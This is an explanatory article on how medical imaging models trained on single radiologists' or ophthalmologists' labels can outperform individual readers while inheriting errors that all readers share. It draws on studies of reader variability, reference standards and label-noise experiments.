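# Why a Model Trained on Individual Readers' Labels Can Beat Each Reader, and Why It Inherits the Errors They All Share

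## Readers, labels and the standard they are judged by

A medical imaging model is a computer program that estimates whether an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, shows a particular disease. Most current models are neural networks built by supervised learning, in which developers collect many images that doctors have already interpreted and adjust the network until its answers match the doctors'. A person who interprets an image and labels it is called a reader. The reader is usually a radiologist for X-rays and scans, and an ophthalmologist for retinal photographs.

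Some of these models make fewer mistakes than the readers who labelled their training images. This is puzzling because training pushes the network to agree with the labels, including the wrong ones. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) rejects the natural expectation that the quality of the training labels sets an upper limit on the network's performance. The usual explanation is that errors peculiar to one reader cancel out over many images, while the network learns the errors that all readers make as if they were correct. Testing this explanation requires knowing where the labels come from and what "accurate" means when the judges are often readers too.

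### Where the labels come from

Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) write in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* that radiology annotation projects generally use one reader per image, which produces single-reader labels. They do this mostly to save money. Labelling needs qualified doctors, there are too few radiologists even for clinical work, and a second reading of every image would double the cost.

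*RSNA Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection (RSNA-IHD) Dataset* (Flanders, Prevedello and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, the Radiological Society of North America's collection of brain CT scans. More than 60 volunteer radiologists marked bleeding on over 25,000 scans. The organisers set aside 100 scans in every 500 for validation and testing, and two additional neuroradiologists read those independently. The other 400 were used for training with one reading each. The developers of another model for the same task, described in *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism*, judged that a second reader could not go over all their scans. They thought it best then to concentrate on the validation and test labels, since networks tolerate unsystematic labelling errors in the training set fairly well.

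Not all training images are labelled by a single reader. Guan and colleagues trained on 126,522 retinal images graded by 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees, and many of the images had more than one grade. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* lists 21 datasets of cervical smear images with a stated number of annotators. Nine had three annotators and only four had one. These counts are per dataset, though, so three annotators may have divided the images among themselves.

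Labels in chest X-ray datasets mostly come from the written reports that hospitals already hold for each examination. Developers run software over the reports to extract the findings, which is cheaper than having experts label the images. According to *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two of the most widely used public collections, CheXpert (224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000), were labelled this way. VinDr-CXR, which experts labelled by looking at the images, has 18,000. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that sets labelled entirely by experts can be much smaller still, often under 1,000 images.

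A report is normally one radiologist's opinion, so a label that software extracts from it is close to a single-reader label, with two more sources of error. First, the software can misread the text. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) compared the labels of a large public chest CT dataset with those that a language model drew from the same reports. Radiologists reviewed 97 general disagreements and sided with the language model in 72. Second, the report may leave out something visible in the image because it had no bearing on the patient's complaint, and the software then records the finding as absent. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026), radiologists confirmed an enlarged heart in 1,080 MIMIC-CXR studies, but the public labels marked it in 14 of them. In nearly all the rest,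 the report had left out the finding.

### How a network uses the labels

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes how a network is trained to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade it as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The network takes in the pixels of a photograph and produces an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, for each grade. It does so through many stages of calculation that use millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training program feeds in an image, compares the output with the grade on file, and shifts the parameters slightly so that this grade would receive a higher probability next time. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. If a reader has graded a moderate case as mild, training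 on that image raises the probability of "mild". After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network can process images that nobody has labelled. To get a yes-or-no answer, the developers choose a threshold and count every probability above it as a yes.

### Measures of accuracy

Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with 100 patients, of whom 10 have the disease. A model calls 5 of those 10 diseased, along with 10 of the 90 healthy patients. It is right about 85 patients, fewer than the 90 that a program would get right by calling everyone healthy. Researchers therefore report two figures, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader or model calls diseased, here 5 of 10, or 50%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls healthy, here 80 of 90, or 89%.

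Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the two against each other at every threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the model's performance across all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The final network of Krause and colleagues had an AUC of 0.986 for moderate or worse retinopathy, so it scored the diseased eye higher in about 986 of every 1,000 such pairs. A human reader who answers yes or no has no adjustable threshold and so appears on the same plot as a single point. If the curve passes above that point, the model can match the reader's specificity and still find more disease.

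All these figures depend on knowing which patients are ill. The reference standard is the labels that evaluators treat as true, ideally obtained by the best method available. For a shadow on a chest X-ray, that might be a biopsy, but in practice the standard is often another reading. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of models that look for inflammation at the root of a tooth, found that 33 of 44 studies used an expert's reading of the same image the model received, and only eight used a reference independent of that image. Accuracy figures from those 33 studies therefore measure agreement with a reader. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* reviews studies of swelling of the optic nerve head. Clinicians also set the standard in most of these, although a lumbar puncture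 can measure intracranial pressure directly.

When the standard has to come from readers, evaluators usually ask several and combine the answers. Under a majority vote, if two readers grade a retina as moderate and one as mild, the label is moderate. A fracture that only one of three readers sees would be left out of the label. Under adjudication, the experts discuss the image until they agree, so one reader with a good reason can persuade the other two. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) shows an X-ray with a broken second rib that individual radiologists had missed but quickly accepted once a colleague pointed to it.

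Duggan and colleagues had two separate panels of three radiologists read about 1,100 chest X-rays and measured agreement on a scale from 0 (no reliability) to 1 (perfect). For an enlarged heart, agreement was 0.51 between single readers from the two panels, 0.66 between the panels' majority votes and 0.68 between their adjudicated labels. For fluid in the lungs, the figures were 0.23, 0.30 and 0.44. Adjudication did not always help, as agreement on nodules was 0.33 with adjudicated labels, slightly below the 0.37 with majority votes. These figures measure whether a second panel would reproduce the label, so a mistake that both panels make counts as agreement.

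Krause and colleagues compared voting and discussion on retinal images. Three retina specialists graded the images, then discussed them to reach adjudicated grades. The majority vote before discussion had a sensitivity of 88.1% for moderate or worse disease, measured against the adjudicated grades. The vote missed the other 11.9% of cases, which the specialists identified only after discussion. When a panel of ophthalmologists disagreed with the adjudicated grade, the most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that can be the only sign of early disease.

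### How often readers disagree

In Guan and colleagues' set of retinal images, two experts agreed on which of five grades to give an image 55.4% of the time. An expert who graded the same image again later repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. If each image has one correct grade, at least one expert is wrong in the 44.6% of comparisons where two experts differ. The experts must therefore be wrong on at least 22.3% of readings on average. The true rate may well be higher, because two experts can also agree on a wrong grade.

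Radiology has similar figures. For *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, one radiologist scored 1,208 chest X-rays twice and put 69% of them in the same severity class both times; nearly all the others moved by one class. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports an experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reinterpreted 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with a colleague's earlier report in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. The sample is too small to read much into that difference, but the radiologists showed no sign of agreeing with themselves more than with each other.

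Raw percentages depend on how many labels there are to choose from and how common each one is, so many researchers prefer Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa measures how much readers agree beyond chance. Two readers who agree on 80% of images, where chance would give 60%, have a kappa of 0.5. Fytas and colleagues had two consultant radiologists label 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing any clinical history. Their agreement varied with the finding. On the four most common findings studied, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily ranged from 0.15 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) to 0.67 for fluid around the lungs.

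When a reader contradicts their own earlier reading of the same image, their profession and training have not changed, so some of the error must come from the occasion. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling as a measurement and divide its error among the item, the labeller and the occasion. They tested this scheme on text. A coarser division is enough to explain how the model can beat each reader and still inherit their common errors. It separates the error peculiar to one reader from the error shared by the whole population of readers.

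### What counts as beating the readers

A model beats its readers if it is more accurate on new images than the individual people who labelled its training data, when both are measured against a reference standard better than either. The images have to be new because a network can memorise the ones it trained on. The standard has to be better than a single reading because a reader scored against his own labels would always be right, and no model could do more than tie. Beating the best reader is harder than beating the typical one, and beating a panel's majority vote is harder still.

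Krause and colleagues showed how much these choices matter when they scored their network and six doctors against the adjudicated grades on 1,813 retinal photographs. In the table, sensitivity and specificity are for detecting moderate or worse disease, while kappa measures agreement across all five grades, with heavier penalties for larger disagreements.

| Reader or model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weighted kappa |
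|---|---|---|---|
| Three ophthalmologists, each alone (lowest to highest) | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% | 0.87 |
| Three retina specialists, each alone (lowest to highest) | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Majority of the retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% | 0.91 |
| Network | 97.1% | 92.3% | 0.84 |

The network found far more of the disease than any doctor but raised many more false alarms, because its developers had set the threshold low, as one would for screening. Its kappa equalled that of the best ophthalmologist but was lower than that of the ophthalmologists' majority vote. Krause and colleagues call the network on par with individual doctors, which seems right. The comparison is a little unfair to the network, since the three retina specialists were scored against a standard they had helped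 to set.

Some chest X-ray models have reportedly done better than that. Fytas and colleagues cite two earlier papers in which networks trained on labels from reports occasionally exceeded groups of radiologists when judged against a reading of the X-rays themselves. They warn that this may happen because the model matches a labelling convention. Radiologists who write reports know the patient's history, while those who label images for research typically do not, and the two kinds of label can differ a great deal. In the Cambridge data, 123 of the 165 X-rays that the image readers marked for atelectasis had no positive label from the report. For one family of models, the atelectasis rankings under the two sets of labels were nearly unrelated (a correlation of about 0.21). Anyone claiming that a model beats its readers therefore has to name the standard and say what the readers knew when they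 gave their answers.

Machine-learning researchers call the source of the training labels the supervisor and the model trained on them the student. In medical imaging the supervisors are doctors, but a supervisor can also be a weaker model.

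## Individual error and shared error

A wrong label usually has more than one cause, and the causes are easiest to separate when the label is a number. Squires, Harkness and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of variable labels on deep learning models trained to predict breast density*, worked with mammograms on which readers had marked the density of the breast tissue along a ten-centimetre line, giving a score from 0 to 100. Write *x* for the image, *r* for the reader and *t* for the occasion of the reading. Any such score is a sum of four terms:

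label(*r*, *x*, *t*) = truth(*x*) + shared error(*x*) + own error(*r*, *x*) + lapse(*r*, *x*, *t*).

The truth is the density that a perfect reference standard would give. The shared error is the average score the image would get if every reader in the population scored it many times, minus the truth. It depends only on the image. A reader's own error is that reader's average score for the image minus the population's average. The lapse is today's score minus the reader's own average for the image. It includes slips of attention and a careful reader's wavering over a borderline image.

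If a breast's true density is 40 and the population's average score for it is 46, the shared error is +6. One reader averages 52 on this image, so her own error is another +6. Today she scores it 49, a lapse of −3 from her average. Her score is 9 points too high, and averaging the whole population's scores would still leave 6 of those points.

Her individual error is the sum of her own error and her lapse, here +3. Individual errors average to zero over the population on every image because they are measured from the population's average. The equation therefore holds for any set of readers, good or bad, and only the size of each term has to be measured.

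Yes-or-no labels fit the same equation if 1 stands for disease and 0 for its absence, but a shared error changes a large panel's majority vote only when it moves the average label across one half. Suppose an X-ray shows a fracture and 70% of the population would report it. The average label is 0.7, so the shared error is −0.3, but a vote among many readers still gives the correct answer. If only 30% would report the fracture, the shared error is −0.7 and a large panel will almost certainly vote the wrong way.

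### Bias and noise

Psychologists who study judgement usually divide error into bias and noise rather than into individual and shared error. In the interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* (Nesterak), Kahneman defines bias as the average error and noise as the variability of error. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein) illustrates both with teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, each firing one shot from their team's rifle. A team whose shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye is biased, and a team whose shots scatter is noisy. The mean squared error, a common measure of total inaccuracy, equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors.

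Bias in this sense is one number for a whole set of cases, whereas the shared error can differ from image to image. If all readers score the same half of the mammograms 10 points too high and the other half 10 points too low, their bias is zero, but every image has a shared error of 10 points that extra readers would not reduce. In everyday use, people also call one radiologist's fixed tendency a bias, which can make it sound like a shared error, although in a large pool of readers it is an individual error.

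Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein split noise further into three kinds in their book *Noise*. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes level noise as variation in people's average answers, such as one judge passing harsher sentences than another. Pattern noise is variation in how individuals respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person, and the article's example is a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. All three are differences between answers, so an organisation can measure them without knowing the right answers. An error that every reader makes on an image causes no disagreement, so it does not count as noise.

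| Part of the label | Nearest term in *Noise* | Average of one reader's repeated labels | Average of many readers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Bias, once averaged over all images | Remains | Remains |
| Own error | Level noise and lasting pattern noise | Remains | Cancels |
| Lapse | Occasion noise | Cancels | Cancels |

### What averaging removes

Suppose that *N* readers score the same images and someone averages their scores. Let each reader's error have variance *s*² across the images, and let *c* be the correlation between any two readers' errors. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances in it. Here there are *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *cs*². Dividing the sum by *N* divides its variance by *N*², so

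variance of the average error = [*Ns*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*cs*²] / *N*² = *s*²(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*N*).

With *s*² = 1 and *c* = 0.3, the variance is 1 for one reader, 0.65 for two, 0.53 for three, 0.37 for ten and 0.307 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.3, however many readers there are.

That floor, *cs*², is the variance of the shared error. Two readers picked at random from the population have unrelated individual errors, so their total errors correlate only through the shared error. The correlation *c* is therefore the fraction of the error variance that is shared. A constant bias doesn't affect variance, so it adds error beyond the floor. If the population scores everything 5 points too high, the average of a thousand readers will also be 5 points too high.

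Averaging repeated readings by one person cannot reduce error as far as averaging readings by different people, because only the lapses cancel and the reader's own error stays. The formula also assumes several labels for each image. A network trained on single-reader labels receives only one per image, so errors can cancel only across different images.

### Whose error counts as shared

Whether a mistake is shared or individual depends on the population of readers. A radiologist who habitually reports a harmless overlap of ribs as a nodule is not making a random error, since he would repeat it if he read the films again. But if he is one of 50 readers who each label the same number of images, and none of the others has the habit, it shifts the population's average by only a fiftieth as much as it shifts his own labels. If he labels every image himself, he is the whole population, and all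 of the error from his habit is shared.

In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) imitated this kind of error in text. They picked an annotator at random and replaced the final labels with that person's wherever the two disagreed, then repeated this with other annotators until the dataset reached the error rate they wanted. They intended this to simulate gaps in annotators' training, which produce systematic but idiosyncratic mistakes.

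A habit taught at one hospital lies between these extremes, and it breaks the assumption that every pair of readers has the same correlation. Suppose the error variance of 1 consists of 0.3 shared by all the country's readers, 0.2 from the hospital where a reader trained, and 0.5 that is personal. The average error of ten readers from ten hospitals has variance 0.3 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.37. For ten readers from one hospital, the variance is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.55, because they share the local habit. If readers from that hospital label the entire dataset, the habit is shared error, and comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

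Readers can also see the same thing and label it differently. Squires and colleagues distinguish real disagreement about how dense a breast is from differences in how readers use the scale. Two readers may rank the mammograms in the same order while one gives higher numbers throughout. They suggest this could happen if one reader rarely sees very dense breasts and tends to spread the breasts he does see across the whole scale. This difference is part of the reader's own error, and pooling replaces it with the population's typical use of the scale.

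For yes-or-no labels, the same difference is one of threshold, and it matters only near the borderline. If every reader puts the chance of a fracture at 40%, those who report anything above 30% will say yes and those who wait for 50% will say no. Their labels conflict even though their perceptions are identical. If most readers wait for 50% but the reference standard counts such cases as fractures, the error is shared. Instructing readers to report at a lower probability would correct it without teaching them to see anything new.

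The definition is hardest to apply when experts disagree about the truth and no further test can settle it, as when two experts differ over whether a retina shows mild or moderate disease. The population's average label still exists, and so does each reader's distance from it, but nobody can tell how much of that average is shared error until someone chooses a reference standard. If the standard is a panel's adjudicated grade, the shared error is the gap between that grade and the average, but if it is the average itself, the shared error is zero by definition, however poor the readers are.

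For tasks where several answers are defensible, Chew and colleagues give each labeller a separate truth, made up of a common interpretation and a stable personal deviation from it. Some of what would otherwise count as a labeller's own error then counts as a legitimate difference of view. They also fitted a model with a single truth for all labellers to four people's judgements of whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs. The tendency to err varied much more between items (variance 0.55) than between labellers (0.09) or trials (0.05), so errors evidently clustered on the difficult items. However, an error here meant a departure from the labellers' consensus, so a mistake they all made would have counted as correct.

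Chong and colleagues could compare a crowd's labels with a standard from outside the crowd. Experts had marked the part of speech of every word in a collection of tweets, and a crowd of less qualified annotators later did the same. The crowd's majority label differed from the experts' label on 20.46% of the items. These errors are largely shared within the crowd, so recruiting more people like its members would mostly repeat them. If the population also includes the experts, part of each error counts as individual, because some members don't make it.

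### How far radiologists' errors coincide

Estimating the terms requires several readers to interpret the same images, preferably more than once. Radiology researchers call this a multi-reader multi-case study. In *Gains in Accuracy from Replicated Readings of Diagnostic Images*, Metz and Shen (1992) divided the variation in readers' ratings into differences among cases, among readers and among repeated readings by the same reader. They used this to predict how much averaging the ratings would raise accuracy, and they found similar gains in computer simulations and in mammogram readings by five radiologists.

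In the most informative experiment, six radiologists rated 529 chest films for five abnormalities, including nodules and rib fractures. Each radiologist rated all the films six times, so lapses could be separated from lasting habits. *Observer variation and the performance accuracy gained by averaging ratings of abnormality* (Swensson, 2000) estimated the components of error in two ways, from the gains in accuracy after averaging and from the correlations between single ratings. An earlier analysis, *Gains in accuracy from averaging ratings of abnormality* (Swensson, Gur and colleagues, 1999), gave somewhat different figures.

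| Part of a reader's variance | 2000, from accuracy gains | 2000, from correlations | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes between one reader's readings of the same film | 48% | 39% | 51% |
| One reader's consistent response to particular films | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| Differences among films that all readers found | 43% | 47% | 35% |

Swensson's percentages describe variance among the diseased films and among the healthy films, measured separately. The differences that all readers found are therefore between films with the same correct answer. Some healthy films looked suspicious to all the radiologists, and some diseased films looked reassuring to them all. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, these differences are shared error, although among the diseased films they must partly reflect how advanced the disease was. In the table, the correlation between two radiologists ranges from 0.35 to 0.47, depending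 only on the method of analysis.

Lapses were three to five times as large as the readers' lasting habits, which is why averaging a radiologist's own repeated readings helped so much. In Swensson's analysis, averaging six readings by one radiologist raised accuracy by 25%, averaging one reading from each of six radiologists raised it by 34%, and averaging all 36 readings raised it by 48%.

Few studies pay for repeated readings. Most analysts rely on statistical models of a single round, and the standard one for simulating ratings is due to Roe and Metz. Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, set it out in full. For one type of scan it amounts to

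rating = average for the patient's true state + case + reader + reader-by-case + remainder.

All readers share the case term, which corresponds to the shared error. The reader and reader-by-case terms make up the reader's own error, and the remainder includes the lapses. The model leaves out differences in readers' general level, because adding a constant to all of one reader's ratings does not change that reader's ROC curve. Its estimates therefore omit differences in threshold, which do affect yes-or-no labels.

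Hillis and colleagues applied a version of the model to a study in which five radiologists looked for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Each of the 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear, had two types of MRI. Among patients with the same true state, 47% of the variance in a radiologist's ratings came from the case, 12% from how the case appeared on the particular type of scan, and 11% from that radiologist's response to the case. The other 30% was left over. Two radiologists who read the same type of scan share the first two components, which implies a correlation of about 0.59 between their ratings. This is higher than the correlation for the chest films, but the estimate is less direct because Hillis and colleagues chose the values so that simulated studies would reproduce the real study's AUC statistics. Without repeated readings, they also could not isolate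 the lapses.

Another widely used model, by Obuchowski and Rockette, concerns each reader's AUC instead of the individual ratings. Its correlations are between errors in AUCs, so they do not show how often two readers mislabel the same patient. In the aortic study, the errors in two radiologists' AUCs had a correlation of 0.43 on the same type of scan, which mainly means that an unusually difficult sample of patients would lower both AUCs. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) quotes correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 from 20 other studies, but these are between one reader's AUCs on two types of image, and all 20 studies used the same 529 cases.

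### Pooled diagnoses

A more practical test is to combine the answers of readers who worked independently and see how much error is left. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 16,813 readings by 101 radiologists of 182 mammograms from women whose cancer status was known. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer for further tests, along with 33.6% of those without it. Wolf and colleagues drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and counted a woman as recalled when enough members had voted to recall her. A group of five could find 86.1% of the cancers while raising about as many false alarms as one radiologist. By requiring more votes for a recall, it could find as many cancers as one radiologist while recalling only 22.6% of the women without cancer.

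If five radiologists erred independently, and each had the average chance of being right on every mammogram, a simple majority would find about 91% of the cancers and recall only 21% of the healthy women. The real groups had to choose between smaller improvements, as we would expect if some cancers are hard for every radiologist to detect and some healthy breasts look suspicious to all of them. The gains also levelled off at around nine radiologists.

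Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs and magnetic resonance imaging*, found the same pattern in images of the lower back. Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists each read 300 X-rays, 50 of which showed a serious abnormality according to clinical findings, laboratory results or further scans. In all 250 random groups of each size tested, the majority vote did better than the average member on a score that adds sensitivity and specificity. The largest improvement came with the increase from one reader to three. The formula predicts this, since averaging three readers removes two thirds of the variance that averaging can remove, and going on to nine removes only another two ninths.

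The effect extends beyond imaging. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians* (2019), Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues combined doctors' ranked lists of possible diagnoses for written cases. Groups of two outperformed individual doctors, and accuracy rose as groups grew to nine. Groups of non-specialists also outperformed single specialists on cases in the specialists' own field.

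Whether a group beats its best member is less certain. The groups in Wolf and colleagues' study did, but Kurvers and colleagues cite earlier experiments on visual tasks in which groups did so only when their members were about equally accurate. When accuracy differed widely, the weaker members made the group less accurate than its best member.

All these studies combined answers that readers gave without consulting one another. In European breast screening, two radiologists commonly read each mammogram separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on. Wolf and colleagues warn that discussion can lead to groupthink, which would make the readers' errors more alike. But it can also rescue a finding that only one reader noticed.

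## What a model learns from one label per image

The groups in these experiments gave several answers for each image, whereas a network trained on single-reader labels gets only one. Its output can still come close to a large panel's answer, because of how training penalises wrong probabilities and because the network gives similar images similar outputs.

### Why the average reader gives the lowest loss

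The loss is the quantity that training reduces. For yes-or-no labels, developers normally use cross-entropy. If the network gives an image a probability *p* of disease, the loss is −log *p* when the label is "diseased" and −log(1 − *p*) when it is "healthy". A confident output that contradicts the label produces a large loss, with no upper limit.

Suppose that a share *q* of the reader population would call a certain kind of image diseased. The training set contains many such images, each with a label from one reader picked at random. The average loss on them is

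*L*(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

The slope of this curve is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*. If 70% of readers would call the image diseased, the average loss is 0.693 for an output of 0.5, 0.611 for 0.7, and 0.765 for 0.9. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the share of readers who would call the image diseased, which is the average of their labels. With several grades, the best output is the share of readers who would choose each grade. For numerical scores such as breast density, developers usually minimise the squared error instead, which is lowest at the readers' mean score.

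In the previous section's terms, the average reader equals the truth plus the shared error, so the network learns both.

The simplest way to turn the output into a diagnosis is to choose the most likely label. With two labels, the image is called diseased when *q* is above one half. This is how a majority of the whole population of readers would have voted, although no vote was taken on any image. With five grades, the rule picks the one that the most readers would choose, even if they are fewer than half.

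The loss doesn't separate the truth from the shared error. If readers flag 30% of a certain kind of image, those images may show a disease that most readers miss, or they may be healthy but sometimes mistaken for diseased. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) describes each annotator by a table of how often they give each label to images of each true class. It shows that infinitely many combinations of such tables and true labels fit the annotators' answers equally well. The paper therefore adds a penalty that makes the estimated annotators as inaccurate as the labels allow. This provably recovers the right combination, even from one label per image, if the annotators are right often enough on average. However, the proof assumes that an annotator's error rate depends only on the true class, so it doesn't allow for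 faint tumours being harder to spot than obvious ones.

### How a network pools single labels

A training image usually has only one label, which isn't enough to calculate *q* for that image. The network instead estimates *q* from similar images, because it processes them all with the same parameters. An adjustment that raises the probability of "mild" for one retina also raises it for retinas that the network represents similarly. If some of those are labeled "moderate", training on them lowers the probability of "mild" again. These adjustments balance when the predicted probability of each label matches its share among the similar images.

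In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) tested this by adding known errors to standard image collections. In one collection of small photographs, they replaced 30% of the labels with labels drawn at random from its ten classes. In any group of similar images, the correct class should then have had 73% of the labels and each wrong class 3%. The network's outputs on new images were close to those shares. They conclude that a network behaves roughly like the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new image the most common label among the most similar training images.

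Labels from different readers on similar images thus work much like a panel's labels on a single image. If each label is right with probability 0.7 and the errors are independent, the majority label is right 95% of the time among 15 similar images and more than 99% of the time among 51.

Labeling errors do not cancel out when similar images all get the same wrong label. Drory and colleagues changed 20% of the labels on handwritten digits. The network still classified nearly all new digits correctly when the errors were scattered at random, but accuracy fell to about 80% when whole groups of similar digits got the same wrong label. The researchers give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle a cat. His errors do harm only if he labels most of the poodles, since otherwise the other annotators' correct labels outnumber his.

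### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose 800 of 1,000 images are normal, 150 show plain disease and 50 show subtle disease. Readers flag 10% of the normal images, 85% of the plain cases and 30% of the subtle ones. An ideal model trained on plenty of these labels, one per image, outputs 0.10, 0.85 and 0.30 for the three groups. The table shows how many images a typical reader and the model would each get right.

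| Kind of image | Number | One reader | Model, cut-off 0.5 | Model, cut-off 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 800 | 720 | 800 | 800 |
| Plain disease | 150 | 127.5 | 150 | 150 |
| Subtle disease | 50 | 15 | 0 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 862.5 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reader is right on 86.25% of the images, and the model is right on 95% with a cut-off of 0.5. The model avoids the reader's 80 false alarms and finds the 22.5 plain cases that the reader would miss. But it misses all the subtle cases, whereas the reader finds 30% of them. Overall sensitivity still rises from 71.25% to 75%, so a study that reported only the overall figures would not reveal the loss on subtle cases.

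The model still gives the subtle cases a higher output than the normal images, and a cut-off of 0.2 finds every one. The labels from the minority of readers who flagged these cases are enough to rank them correctly, even though a majority vote would discard those labels.

The example favours the model by treating all normal images alike. Suppose readers flag 80 of the normal images 28% of the time and the other 720 only 8% of the time, which still averages 10%. A cut-off of 0.2 now finds every diseased image but also produces 80 false alarms. The model's specificity is then 90%, the same as the reader's, and its sensitivity is 100%, compared with the reader's 71.25%. It classifies 920 images correctly, fewer than with a cut-off of 0.5, so the better cut-off depends on how much worse it is to miss disease than to raise a false alarm.

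If readers flag subtle cases only 10% of the time, as often as they flag normal images, the model gives both the same output and no cut-off can separate them. Counting ties as half, the AUC in the original example falls from 1 to 0.875. If readers flag subtle cases even less often than normal images, lowering the cut-off would flag every normal image before any subtle case.

Even when readers flag the subtle cases more often than the normal images, the network can score them higher only if it can tell the two kinds of image apart. If it can't, it gives all 50 subtle cases and all 800 normal images a score of about 0.11, the share of positive labels in the combined group.

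### Who reads which image

The derivation assumed that images reach readers at random. If they don't, the model learns the average answer of the people who read each kind of image, weighted by how many of those images each person labelled. If trainees read most of the night-time scans, and those scans look different from daytime ones, the model will learn mostly the trainees' answers for them.

Readers differ enough for this to matter. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Gentzkow, Chan and Yu (2021) studied radiologists who were assigned cases almost at random, so differences between their patients would not explain differences between their diagnoses. Their rates of pneumonia diagnosis still varied widely. In the working paper version, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) estimated that skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. The less skilled radiologists also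 used lower thresholds for diagnosis, apparently because they considered a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm. If such a radiologist read most of one kind of image, the model would learn the weaker skill and the lower threshold for that kind.

A similar problem arises when the network can tell from an image who read it. Suppose one hospital's scanner produces a recognisable texture and the hospital's radiologists read all its scans. The network can then learn a separate average for that hospital. In the previous section's example, all the country's readers shared 0.3 of the error variance, and readers from the same hospital shared a further 0.2. If the network can't identify the hospital from the image, the local habits average out and 0.3 remains, but if it can, it can learn each hospital's habits and 0.5 remains.

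X-ray machines leave traces in images that affect networks. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* trained one kind of network to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays from two institutions and three manufacturers. Adding images from another institution did not change performance, but adding images from another manufacturer's machine lowered it by up to 8%. The networks also failed to carry over between machines with different types of response function, which determines how X-ray exposure becomes image brightness. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that performance varied between hospital systems, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. These results don't show that a network uses such traces to imitate local readers, which would also require the readers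 to differ consistently between sites. Developers who know which reader labelled each image could check by testing whether a network can predict the reader from the image.

### When the network memorises its labels

With enough training, a large network can reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. Its outputs on the training images then no longer match the average reader's probability of giving each label, and it may not act like a majority vote on new images either.

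In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to sort photographs into animals and objects. They relabelled 30% of the cats as objects and trained the network until it fitted every label. Since 70% of the cats still had the right label, the best possible rule would call every new cat an animal. The network instead called about 30% of new cats objects, although the training labels didn't identify which animals were cats. Its classification of other animals was largely unaffected.

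In another experiment, they mislabelled photographs of one class as another at rates from 0 to 100%. A majority vote would switch from the right class to the wrong one at 50%, but the network's error rate rose steadily with the error rate in the labels. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) likewise argues that the predictions of a network trained on wrong labels have the same distribution as those labels.

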